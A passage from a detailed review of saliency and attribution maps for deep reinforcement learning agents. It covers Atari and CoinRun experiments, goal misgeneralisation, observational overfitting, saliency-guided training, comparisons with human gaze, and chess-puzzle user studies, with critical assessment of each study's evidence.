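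In the parking task, the arm has to reach a joystick and then steer a toy car into a marked area. The body readings' share rose early in training, when most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick. The camera's share grew later, once parking the car brought the reward. In the other task, a screen shows which button to press. Both channels had substantial shares from the start. The camera's share grew as correct presses became more frequent, but the body readings' share remained larger.

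The researchers suspected that the agents were locating the fixed buttons from the arm's posture and using the camera only to read the screen. To test this, they compared ten agents trained on fixed buttons with ten trained on buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a significantly larger share in the moving task (p = 0.009), a gap of 1.31 standard deviations.

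With the plain gradient, the buttons' average share was again higher in the moving task, but the difference did not reach the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. They report only that p was above 0.01, so the difference might have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. With ten agents in each group, this result does not differ much from the p of 0.009 found with the other method.

A more serious problem is that the two groups differed greatly in skill. The agents with fixed buttons averaged 76.4, and those with moving buttons averaged −4.5. The second group had hardly learned the task, so the larger share shows only that their networks responded to the buttons, not that the agents could use them. The result fits the shortcut explanation, but a better test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones. If the agent relied on posture, it should reach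 for the old positions.

### Do the saliency methods agree?

Beylier and colleagues repeated much of the analysis with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. When they compared the methods on the custom Pong games, they also included the background in the count. The three other methods placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP placed a larger share of its relevance on the objects than any of them.

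The researchers took this as support for LRP, but their argument rests on plausibility, because people expect to see saliency on objects. With their Atari settings, LRP follows only positive contributions, in proportion to each unit's activity, and bright objects tend to produce more activity than an empty black area. In the two-input network, the same settings gave the same picture as guided backpropagation. Some of LRP's focus on objects may therefore come from the rule and would appear whatever the agent had learned.

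A method can also favour the labelled objects while placing 60% of its saliency on the background. If the objects cover 5% of the screen, the remaining 40% is eight times what an even spread would give them. But the background share affects how to read the profiles, because an object with half of the profile then has at most 20% of the map.

| Finding | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Perturbation |
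|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN favour the bricks in Breakout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profiles differ by algorithm in Breakout and Space Invaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First ball favoured in distractor Pong, second in dual Pong | Yes, less distinct than LRP | Yes, less distinct than LRP | Yes, less distinct than LRP |
| Buttons have a larger share when they move | On average, but inconclusive | Not tested | Not tested |

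The main contrasts between groups of agents therefore stayed the same when the method changed, although the shares of saliency on individual objects shifted. For A2C and PPO agents in Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks much more weight than the other methods did, which makes these agents look more dependent on the bricks than the colour test suggests. The researchers thought that saliency from the ball or the score might spread into the area of the bricks and grow during the averaging. Another possibility is that the added noise activates hidden units that are inactive in a real frame.

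In the Pong games, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the perturbation method also gave the agent's displayed score more weight than LRP did. The researchers suggested that these less precise maps assign the paddle's saliency to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. But the test with altered scores showed that the display did influence the dual agents, so LRP may have understated its influence, at least for those agents.

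The comparison did not include guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, so it does not support the methods that Rosynski and colleagues favoured. Because a profile is a total over an object and an average over frames, two methods can also agree on it while producing very different pictures of any single frame.

### Larger and faster objects

A difference in results between two environments may come from the visualisation method or from the agent. Beylier and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by varying the size and speed of the objects in the custom Pong game, with three A2C agents for each setting.

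Doubling the size of the ball made its share much larger even before training had begun. The agent can't have learned anything by then, so this part of the difference comes from the method and the untrained network. A larger ball gets a larger share even if every pixel of every object has the same score. Suppose the ball covers 4 pixels and the two paddles together cover 32. The ball's share is then 4/36, or 11%. If the ball becomes twice as wide and twice as high, it covers 16 pixels and its share rises to 16/48, or 33%.

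But the difference also grew during training. The paddles' shares fell when the ball was large but rose slightly in the normal game. Agents also learned faster with the large ball, taking about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, and needed about 5 million when everything in the game was smaller. The researchers concluded that the agents relied more on following the ball when it was easy to see. This is plausible, but the growing difference could still come partly from the method, because any increase in the response to each pixel of the ball adds four times as much to the total when the ball has four times as many pixels.

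Changing the speed is a cleaner experiment because the objects keep their size, although a faster ball leaves larger gaps between its positions in the four stacked frames. When only the ball became faster, the share of the agent's own paddle grew considerably and eventually exceeded the opponent's. These agents needed about 4 million steps to learn.

This fits the earlier prediction about advantages, since a faster ball leaves the agent less time to correct a poor move, so the position of its paddle matters more. An object's saliency can therefore differ between environments because mistakes are harder to correct in one of them, even if the object looks the same and the method works equally well in both.

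### The same task in different shades

Appearance can also change what the agent learns. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 agents to use the simulated arm to point at a target or follow a moving target. They varied the brightness of the target and arm, the background, and whether a distracting object was absent, still or moving. They made no saliency maps, but their results affect what a faithful map should look like.

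When a still distractor had the same shape as the target, agents could tell them apart only by brightness, and they did worse as the two became closer in brightness. When the distractor moved, its brightness made almost no difference to pointing. How much a property of an object matters can therefore depend on what else is on the screen.

Agents trained with black objects on a black background scored best but coped worst with any change of brightness. (A target as bright as its background should be invisible, so the network presumably received some other cue, perhaps shading.) Other agents often coped well if the order of brightness stayed the same, for example if the target remained darker than the background. Selder and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on black may treat every pixel above zero as an object. If so, a faithful map of this agent would highlight whatever is visible,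 and a map of an agent trained on grey could look quite different even though the task is the same. This possibility is relevant to Atari games, many of which have black backgrounds.

Most settings had only one agent, with 20 trials for pointing. For an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between two settings could easily be due to chance. The broader patterns are more reliable because they are based on many agents.

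### What the profiles leave out

An attention profile can only include objects that somebody has labelled. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues labelled the ball, paddle, bricks and score. If an agent used the side walls or the number of lives left, the saliency there would count as background and be left out of the profile. The profile also can't represent a relation, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. Saliency on both objects could come from an agent that compares their positions or from one that responds to each separately.

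The researchers tested how much the labels matter by labelling 100 frames of the parking task at four levels of detail and then adding errors. Removing a label changed the profile most when the labels marked a few large objects, whereas mislabelling a part changed it most when they marked many small parts. The test used a single agent, and the smallest parts were close to the limit of what the maps could resolve.

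In their 2024 procedure, Beylier and colleagues also restricted the choice of frames, keeping only those in which all the objects were present and none overlapped. This makes the shares comparable, but it can exclude the moment when the ball touches the paddle or a brick. In a game like Ms Pac-Man, where fruit appears only occasionally, requiring every object to be visible would select unusual moments. Averaging over frames can also hide the importance of an object that matters only in rare states, like the oxygen gauge in Seaquest.

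None of these experiments isolated the effect of sparse reward. The dual version of Pong made rewards more frequent, but it also changed which ball gave a reward and how that ball moved. In the parking task, the source of the reward shifted as the agent improved, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from the effect of training. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared Grad-CAM maps of curiosity-driven and ordinary agents in CoinRun, which has a sparse reward, but the agents differed in both learning algorithm and reward.

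A direct test would use two versions of the single-ball Pong that differ only in the timing of the reward. In one, the agent would receive its points after each rally, and in the other, it would receive them all at the end of the game. The screen, the motion and the total reward would be the same. Agents with the delayed reward would probably learn more slowly, so the researcher would have to compare agents of equal skill rather than equal training.

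## Maps and generalisation: varied levels and distracting backgrounds

An agent trained on one fixed game can rely on anything that correlates with reward there, such as a score display or a memorised sequence of screens. If the game changes from level to level, many of these shortcuts stop working. The agent is then more likely to respond to the objects that matter under the rules, and a faithful map of the agent should be easier for a person to read. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI examined this idea in CoinRun, a game in which a program generates a new layout for each level.

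### From a hidden layer to the state value

The PPO agent trained for about 2 billion steps. At each step, it received a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. It had no memory, but two grey squares in the corner of the image showed its horizontal and vertical speed. Since only the coin brings a reward, the state value estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

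The researchers traced the value back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers rather than to the pixels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret. If A(x) is the activity of this layer for observation x, and F is the rest of the network, then V(x) = F(A(x)). They applied integrated gradients to F, with a layer of zeros as the baseline. This gives a score for each position in each of the layer's 32 channels, and the scores add up to V(x) − F(0). A positive score means the activity there raises the estimated chance of success.

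Thirty-two maps per frame are too many to view, so the researchers grouped the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. The factorisation approximates each row as a mixture of a few patterns, using no negative numbers. For example, the rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) need only the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Because attributions can be negative, the researchers entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows.

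Each pattern is a feature, which the researchers named by looking at the patches of game frames where it was strongest. Some features picked out coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The final map shows each feature in its own colour.

These maps helped explain some errors. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

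The signs of the scores were less reliable. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions predict equally well, but the second gives the wall a negative score. The researchers suspected that such correlations explained some of the unexpected signs.

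### Blinding the agent to an obstacle

To check the features, the researchers edited the network. If v is the pattern for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activity that lies along v. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. They made a second edited network for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

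| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

This is strong evidence that the network used the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, since other failures did not increase. The agent also still saw ordinary screens, which avoids a weakness of edits to the game. The edit for enemies was less precise. It raised failures from enemies moving right about eightfold, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

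The network detected buzzsaws only partly through the buzzsaw feature. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase in these failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. A map of this feature alone would understate how much the network responds to buzzsaws. The edits also can't confirm the scores in any single frame, because they test a feature over thousands of levels.

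### Training on fewer levels

The researchers then trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. They extracted eight features from each network in the same way as before. Two researchers independently scored how interpretable the features were, without being told how many levels the agents had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. The table gives the two agents' average success rate on unseen levels and the average of the four interpretability scores.

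| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so the differences on unseen levels come from generalisation. The success rate on unseen levels and interpretability both rose overall with the number of training levels, but not at the same rate. From 100 to 1,000 levels, the success rate rose by 11 percentage points while interpretability did not improve. From 3,000 to 30,000, the success rate rose by only 9 points while interpretability more than doubled.

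The scores are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9% interpretable. The scorers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents trained on few levels had smoother graphs of the state value. The researchers stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They described the results as mainly illustrative.

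### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers designed this experiment to test their diversity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network usually develops features that people can interpret at some level of abstraction when its training environments vary enough at that level, and usually doesn't when they vary too little. An agent that can memorise its levels does not need features that work on other levels, and people mostly understand features that apply generally. The researchers did not claim that variety is always enough, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

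The level of abstraction matters because CoinRun rearranges objects but draws them with a small set of images and keeps the same rules. This matches the researchers' finding that the interpretable features were in the third layer, which located objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised small arrangements of coloured pixels, and later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to understand.

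One experiment did not fit the hypothesis. The researchers tried to generate images that strongly excite a chosen unit, which works well on image classifiers, but beyond the first layer they got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated object images did not help. They suggested that the variety must be of a kind that the task forces the agent to deal with. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can always attribute a failure to the wrong kind of variety.

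A more basic problem is that the scoring rewarded plausibility. The researchers said, for example, that background objects should not affect the value. With 100 training levels, the agent's value rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if it had memorised the number of steps remaining, and its features focused on background objects. If the agent did use the background in this way, the map was faithful and revealed a real weakness, but the scoring counted it as uninterpretable.

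The experiment therefore supports the claim that maps look more sensible when training is more varied, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful. To test this, a researcher could repeat the network edits on agents trained with few levels and check whether removing a "background" feature disrupts their play.

### When the coin moves

Some things stay the same even across 100,000 levels. In ordinary CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved it elsewhere for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), their agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

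Later work confirmed this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents coped with a coin anywhere in the level if its position had varied within the last 20% of the level during training.

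These experiments test the diversity hypothesis only indirectly, because they concern what the agents pursue and not how readable their features are. They do support the idea that the kind of variety matters more than the number of levels. They also show that value maps can be misread. The coin can raise the state value on a map because the agent is pursuing the coin, or merely because the coin signals that the end is near. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic in their agents had learned different substitutes for the real goal, so a map of the critic may be a poor guide to where the actor will go.

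The OpenAI agent played a slightly different version of CoinRun, and it may have behaved differently if the coin had moved. We can't tell from its coin feature, even though the feature is clear and well labelled.

### Observational overfitting

Scenery can cause the same problem. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used "observational overfitting" to describe an agent relying on parts of the observation that correlate with progress in the training levels but don't affect how the game works. Their example was *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward by moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner, clouds and background textures. As the agent advances, the timer goes up and the scenery moves backwards.

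These were perturbation maps, made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, so they provide no evidence about gradient maps. Song and colleagues also tested what the maps suggested. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points, so the scoreboard contained enough information to memorise the levels. When they trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The map had therefore highlighted something that harmed performance on new levels, although the improvement was modest.

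To study the problem without the complications of a real game, they split each observation into two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, f is the part that stays the same in every level, g is the part that changes between levels, and h combines them. Training can't always separate f from g. For example, suppose the state is one number s, the correct action is also s, and the observation is the pair (s, cs), where c is 1 in the training level and −1 in a test level. The policy computes a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights k₁ and k₂.

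| Weights, which are also the gradient map | Action in training | Action in the test level |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | s | s |
| (0.5, 0.5) | s | 0 |
| (0, 1) | s | −s |

All three policies are perfect in training, so they differ in their gradient maps but not in their reward. Gradient descent from zero weights arrives at (0.5, 0.5), because the training level favours neither number. If training also includes a level with c = −1, only (1, 0) works in both levels. Song and colleagues proved for a related linear problem that gradient descent can't remove the reliance on the changing part with only one training level.

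How much agents overfit also depended on the environment. In simulated control tasks with ten training levels each, further training clearly improved performance on unseen levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not in others. The changing part of the observation was constructed the same way in every task, so the difference came from the tasks themselves. A highlighted background may therefore be a more serious warning in some environments than in others.

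### Using the maps in training

If a map can reveal that an agent relies on the background, a researcher might use it during training to discourage this. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, did so for simulated robots controlled from images. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method for continuous actions whose critic learns Q-values. They computed a guided backpropagation map of the Q-value and turned it into a mask M, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and sets the rest to 0. Their first addition to training was a penalty for any difference between the Q-values of the full and masked images:

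L = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The penalty pushes the critic to depend only on the pixels it already scores highly. The second addition blends the image with a random photograph and trains the network to predict the original mask from the blend. To do this well, the network must recognise the important pixels despite the distraction.

All agents trained for 500,000 steps with one fixed background and were then tested with videos in its place. In the hard version of the test, shown below, the videos also replaced the ground and shadows.

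| Task | SAC | With the penalty | With mask prediction | With both (SGQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 122 | 344 | 226 | 739 |
| Walker, stand | 231 | 696 | 769 | 851 |
| Ball in cup | 101 | 190 | 203 | 782 |
| Cartpole | 158 | 228 | 294 | 544 |
| Finger, spin | 20 | 352 | 385 | 822 |
| Average | 126 | 362 | 375 | 747 |

The gains are large in every task, but they don't all reflect better generalisation. In the ball-in-cup task, plain SAC averaged only 284 against the training background, compared with 971 for SGQN, so it had often failed to learn the task. In cartpole, by contrast, both agents did about equally well in training (850 and 839), so the rise from 158 to 544 must come from coping better with the videos.

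The comparison with SAC also combines the effect of the maps with that of the blended photographs. SVEA, which trains the critic on altered images without maps, averaged 468 on the same tests. SODA, which also trains on blended images and adds a prediction task but uses no maps, averaged 430, more than mask prediction alone. The maps produced a clear advantage over these methods only when Bertoin and colleagues used them in both ways.

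### Results in other environments

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended the penalty to altered images. With this change alone, the average return on the hard videos was 733, against 467 for SVEA. The two methods are similar apart from the maps, though they may differ in other details, so this comparison gives a fairer estimate of what the maps contribute. The benefit ranged from 166 points for cartpole to 396 for the spinning finger. The full method, which also trains the agent to predict the next state and to act consistently, averaged 853.

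But saliency-guided training did not help in every environment. Sun and colleagues (2025) also tested a robot arm that had to reach a target, push an object or put a peg in a box. On scenes with new colours and textures, SGQN averaged 36.7 and SVEA 48.5, although SGQN had done better in training. With complex images on the table, SGQN averaged 42.0 and SVEA 46.7, and SGQN led only in the peg task. In a driving simulator, SGQN drove further than SVEA on average in changed weather (208 against 162), but SVEA drove much further in a wet sunset (125 against 39).

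*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) applied the idea to agents that train without any reward. The agent learns from recordings of moving robots to predict which features of the environment it will encounter if it follows a given skill. When it later receives a few examples of a rewarded task, it works out which skill fits the reward and uses it without further training.

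The researchers masked each image using the gradient of the agent's value estimate. They trained the network to predict the next state from the masked image and the action, and to identify the action from the masked image and the next state. Removing this whole component lowered the average return from 439 to 345 for the walker and from 485 to 352 for a four-legged robot. The return fell from 50 to 44 for a robot arm, and only from 602 to 600 for the cheetah, a running robot. The cheetah result may not generalise, because this comparison used only one of the study's four datasets.

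This component includes the prediction tasks as well as the maps. A separate experiment on the walker isolates the effect of the maps by varying the weight on the masked images. At a weight of 0, the network still learns to make the predictions, but only from full images.

| Walker task | Weight 0 (no maps) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 544 | 671 | 583 |
| Walk | 354 | 520 | 484 |
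| Run | 156 | 194 | 169 |
| Flip | 310 | 369 | 346 |
| Average | 341 | 439 | 396 |

Without the maps, the average was 341, almost the same as the 345 without the whole component. The prediction tasks therefore seem to have contributed nothing on their own here, and the masks account for the gain. Putting too much weight on the masks reduced the gain. Sun and colleagues (2026) attributed this to the network losing information about how the robot moves.

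### Why a higher return is only indirect evidence

A mask can help even if it misrepresents what the network uses, so the benefit from the maps does not show that they were faithful. Suppose a walker's critic depends only on the legs. An edge filter would outline the whole body and so misrepresent the critic. Yet if the mask kept the body and removed most of the background, training with it could still make the agent less sensitive to background videos. This possibility is hard to dismiss for SGQN because it uses guided backpropagation, which some researchers have compared to an edge detector. The ablation by Bertoin and colleagues did not include masks from an edge filter or random masks of the same size, either of which would help to test this explanation.

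Conversely, an agent with a faithful map can still earn a low return. In the example with weights k₁ and k₂, suppose the mask keeps only the second number, which changes between levels. The penalty then pushes k₁ towards 0, and training ends at (k₁, k₂) = (0, 1). This agent's gradient map is perfectly faithful, but the agent does the opposite of what it should in the test level. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the initial maps are reasonably good.

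The example also shows that this kind of training can make a map accurate, because the agent ends up relying on whichever number the mask keeps. Maps of SGQN agents may therefore be more faithful than maps of ordinary agents, but this would be little evidence of how well guided backpropagation explains agents trained without it.

Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the maps more directly by comparing them with the pixels relevant to each task. This tests only whether the maps are plausible, since the agent may use other pixels, but the results can be compared with the returns. The F1 score combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted. SVEA scored 0.462 and SGQN 0.463, but their average returns on the same hard videos were 467 and 747.

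## Comparisons with human gaze and tests on people

Sun and colleagues scored maps against the pixels relevant to a task. Some researchers have instead compared maps with what people look at or consider important, which measures plausibility. Others have shown maps to people and tested whether they could then judge the agent correctly. These tests can be more informative than the comparisons, because the researchers may know something about the agent that the participants have to find out. Most of the studies with people used perturbation maps or attention layers, so they provide little direct evidence about gradient maps.

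### Gaze in six Atari games

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared saliency maps of PPO agents with human gaze in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues rather than gradient maps, because gradient maps may highlight regions without relevant objects. They therefore chose the method partly for the plausibility of its maps, which they then measured.

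The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, a collection of eye-tracking recordings of people playing Atari games. The games ran almost frame by frame, which gave the players time to look around. Their scores were about 35 times better than the human scores in earlier research.

Agents and skilled players reach different screens, so the recordings often contain no gaze data for a screen that an agent reached. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict gaze. On recordings it had not seen, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the real gaze, ranging from 0.45 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.67 in Ms Pac-Man. Some differences between games may come from the gaze predictions rather than the agents.

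They used two measures to compare an agent's map P with a human map Q, after scaling each to add up to 1. The first was the ordinary correlation coefficient. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the maps agree better:

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P)

The correlation equally penalises highlighting a region that people don't look at and failing to highlight one that they do. A region that people ignore adds nothing to the divergence, because Q is 0 there. Guo and colleagues wanted a measure like the divergence because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it.

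The two measures can disagree. Suppose a Breakout screen has four regions and people look only at the ball and paddle:

| Region | Human map | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| Paddle | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Score display | 0 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Bricks | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Correlation with the human map | | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Divergence from the human map | | 1.29 | 0.51 |

Map A has the better correlation and Map B the better divergence, but A almost misses the paddle and B highlights the score most strongly.

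### Agreement during training

For each game, Guo and colleagues made saliency maps of the same 100 frames using networks saved at different points in training. The maps' average correlation with predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present before the agents had learned anything, probably because conspicuous objects affect an untrained network and also attract people's eyes.

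Agreement also tended to rise with the agents' scores. The table shows how strongly the score correlated with three measures of agreement during training. The first two compare the agents' maps with predicted gaze and with a simple map of motion on the screen. The third uses recorded eye fixations on screens from human games, and measures the share of fixated pixels that had above-average values in the agents' maps. The last column gives the discount factor that produced the most human-like maps.

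| Game | Predicted gaze | Motion | Recorded fixations | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.9 and 0.99 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | −0.46 | 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the measure |
| Ms Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No points scored | No points scored | No points scored | 0.99 |

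Guo and colleagues overstated their finding when they called small changes in agreement with human gaze reliable predictors of changes in performance. Scores and agreement both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. In Ms Pac-Man, agreement with the motion map predicted the score almost as well as agreement with gaze did. In Montezuma's Revenge, agreement with gaze rose even though the agents never scored a point.

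They also concluded that recorded fixations gave the same main results. That is true of most games, but in Frostbite the correlation changed from 0.79 to a statistically non-significant −0.46.

Comparing trained agents from other algorithms avoids the problem of training time. Across five games, the average correlation between an agent's score and its agreement with human gaze was 0.63. It ranged from 0.30 in Frostbite, which was not significant, to 0.93 in Ms Pac-Man. The researchers excluded the score display from this comparison because value-based agents such as DQN respond to it. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed a real difference between those agents and people.

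### The discount factor

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999. Averaged over all six games, the maps were most human-like at 0.9, below the default of 0.99. In Breakout, the map mainly highlighted the ball at 0.9, the number of lives left at 0.9999, and both at 0.99. In Seaquest, the map highlighted the oxygen gauge only above 0.9.

This fits the definition of the return. A reward 50 steps away counts about 0.005 times as much as an immediate one when the discount factor is 0.9, and 0.61 times as much when it is 0.99. An agent with the lower factor therefore gains little return from responding to a gauge that will matter only much later.

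People rarely look at an on-screen gauge, because they can remember its state between checks. A saliency map that correctly highlights the gauge may therefore agree less with human gaze, even though the gauge matters to human players too.

In Seaquest and Ms Pac-Man, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 scored 15% and 18% more than the default agents. Guo and colleagues suggested that a shorter horizon helped these agents respond to urgent threats. This is plausible, but the discount factor affects learning in many ways, so the change in the maps may not explain the higher scores.

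### Mistakes and unfamiliar screens

Human gaze might help explain why an agent fails. Guo and colleagues took 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway because the agent played it almost perfectly. They reasoned that lower agreement with human gaze than usual would mean the agent had missed the relevant objects, and higher agreement would mean it had detected them but acted badly.

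Agreement fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite and rose in Ms Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms Pac-Man frame, both maps marked Ms Pac-Man and an approaching ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

This reasoning is useful for choosing frames to investigate, but it can't establish what caused a mistake. Agreement may rise before a death because a nearby threat dominates both maps. A highlighted ghost also doesn't show that the network has learned that ghosts are dangerous.

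The researchers then used late-game screens from expert play that the agents had never reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these screens contained new objects, such as Frostbite's polar bear. It rose in Seaquest and Ms Pac-Man, where familiar objects only became faster and more numerous. Agreement measured on one stage of a game may therefore not hold for later stages, especially in games that keep introducing new objects.

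### Scoring built-in attention maps

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, compared the attention maps of several network designs with recorded fixations from Atari-HEAD. They did not score any gradient maps.

One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. Chance would give a score of 0. The table shows this measure for three designs, with the average game score in brackets. The researchers designed Sparse FLS themselves and adapted the other two from earlier work.

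| Game | DAQN | RS-PPO | Sparse FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 (601) | 0.95 (605) | 0.51 (624) |
| Enduro | 0.59 (2,182) | 0.92 (3,851) | 1.59 (5,094) |
| Ms Pac-Man | 0.88 (3,111) | 0.94 (3,943) | 0.63 (5,421) |
| Seaquest | 0.33 (1,453) | 0.96 (1,670) | 0.56 (2,440) |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 (2,096) | 1.78 (2,562) | 1.66 (9,359) |

Sparse FLS had the highest game score of the three designs in every game, but its maps agreed best with human gaze only in Enduro. No design agreed best with gaze in all games. The game scores varied a great deal, and the differences in Breakout are negligible, but the results are still evidence against the idea that better agents always have more human-like maps.

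Nikulin and colleagues wrote that all their models did better than random, but one of their designs, Dense FLS, scored −0.14 in Ms Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders.

A second measure, the shuffled area under the curve, corrects for people's habit of looking at the same parts of the screen. It tests whether a map gives higher values to the points people looked at in a given frame than to points they looked at in other frames. In Enduro, Sparse FLS scored only 0.53, where chance is 0.5. Its high score in the table may reflect where people usually look in Enduro rather than what mattered in each frame. The correlation and divergence that Guo and colleagues used don't correct for this habit.

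*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derived attention maps from recordings of human play without using gaze data. In six Atari games, these maps matched the eye-tracking maps significantly better than the agents' maps did. If the method works equally well for people and agents, this suggests that the agents' lower agreement comes at least partly from using different information.

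### Expert answers in chess

Chess puzzles provide an unusually clear human standard for judging saliency maps. In 2019, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. Pieces marked by a majority counted as important. The researchers then tested whether saliency maps of the chess program Stockfish ranked these pieces highest.

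SARFA, which isolates changes specific to one action, had an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning it would rank an important piece above an unimportant one about 92% of the time. It did better than the blurring formula of Greydanus and colleagues and a method by Iyer and colleagues that measures the fall in the chosen move's Q-value.

This is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces that make a move strong, but weaker evidence about how a learned network works. Stockfish chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring positions with a heuristic, so it can recalculate the consequences when a piece is removed. The map may therefore match the experts' choices because Stockfish and the experts both evaluate the position correctly. A poorly trained network might choose the same move for a bad reason, and a faithful map of that network should differ from the experts' choices. The experiment also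 can't test plain gradients, because Stockfish is not fully differentiable.

Puri and colleagues next gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a map of the correct move.

| What players saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blurring formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
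| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points, but players did worse with either of the other maps than with none. The paper describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures. It reports no significance tests. Each map was made for the correct move, so a good one served as a hint. The test therefore measured whether the maps helped people play chess, not whether they helped people understand Stockfish.

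### Spotting a planted cue

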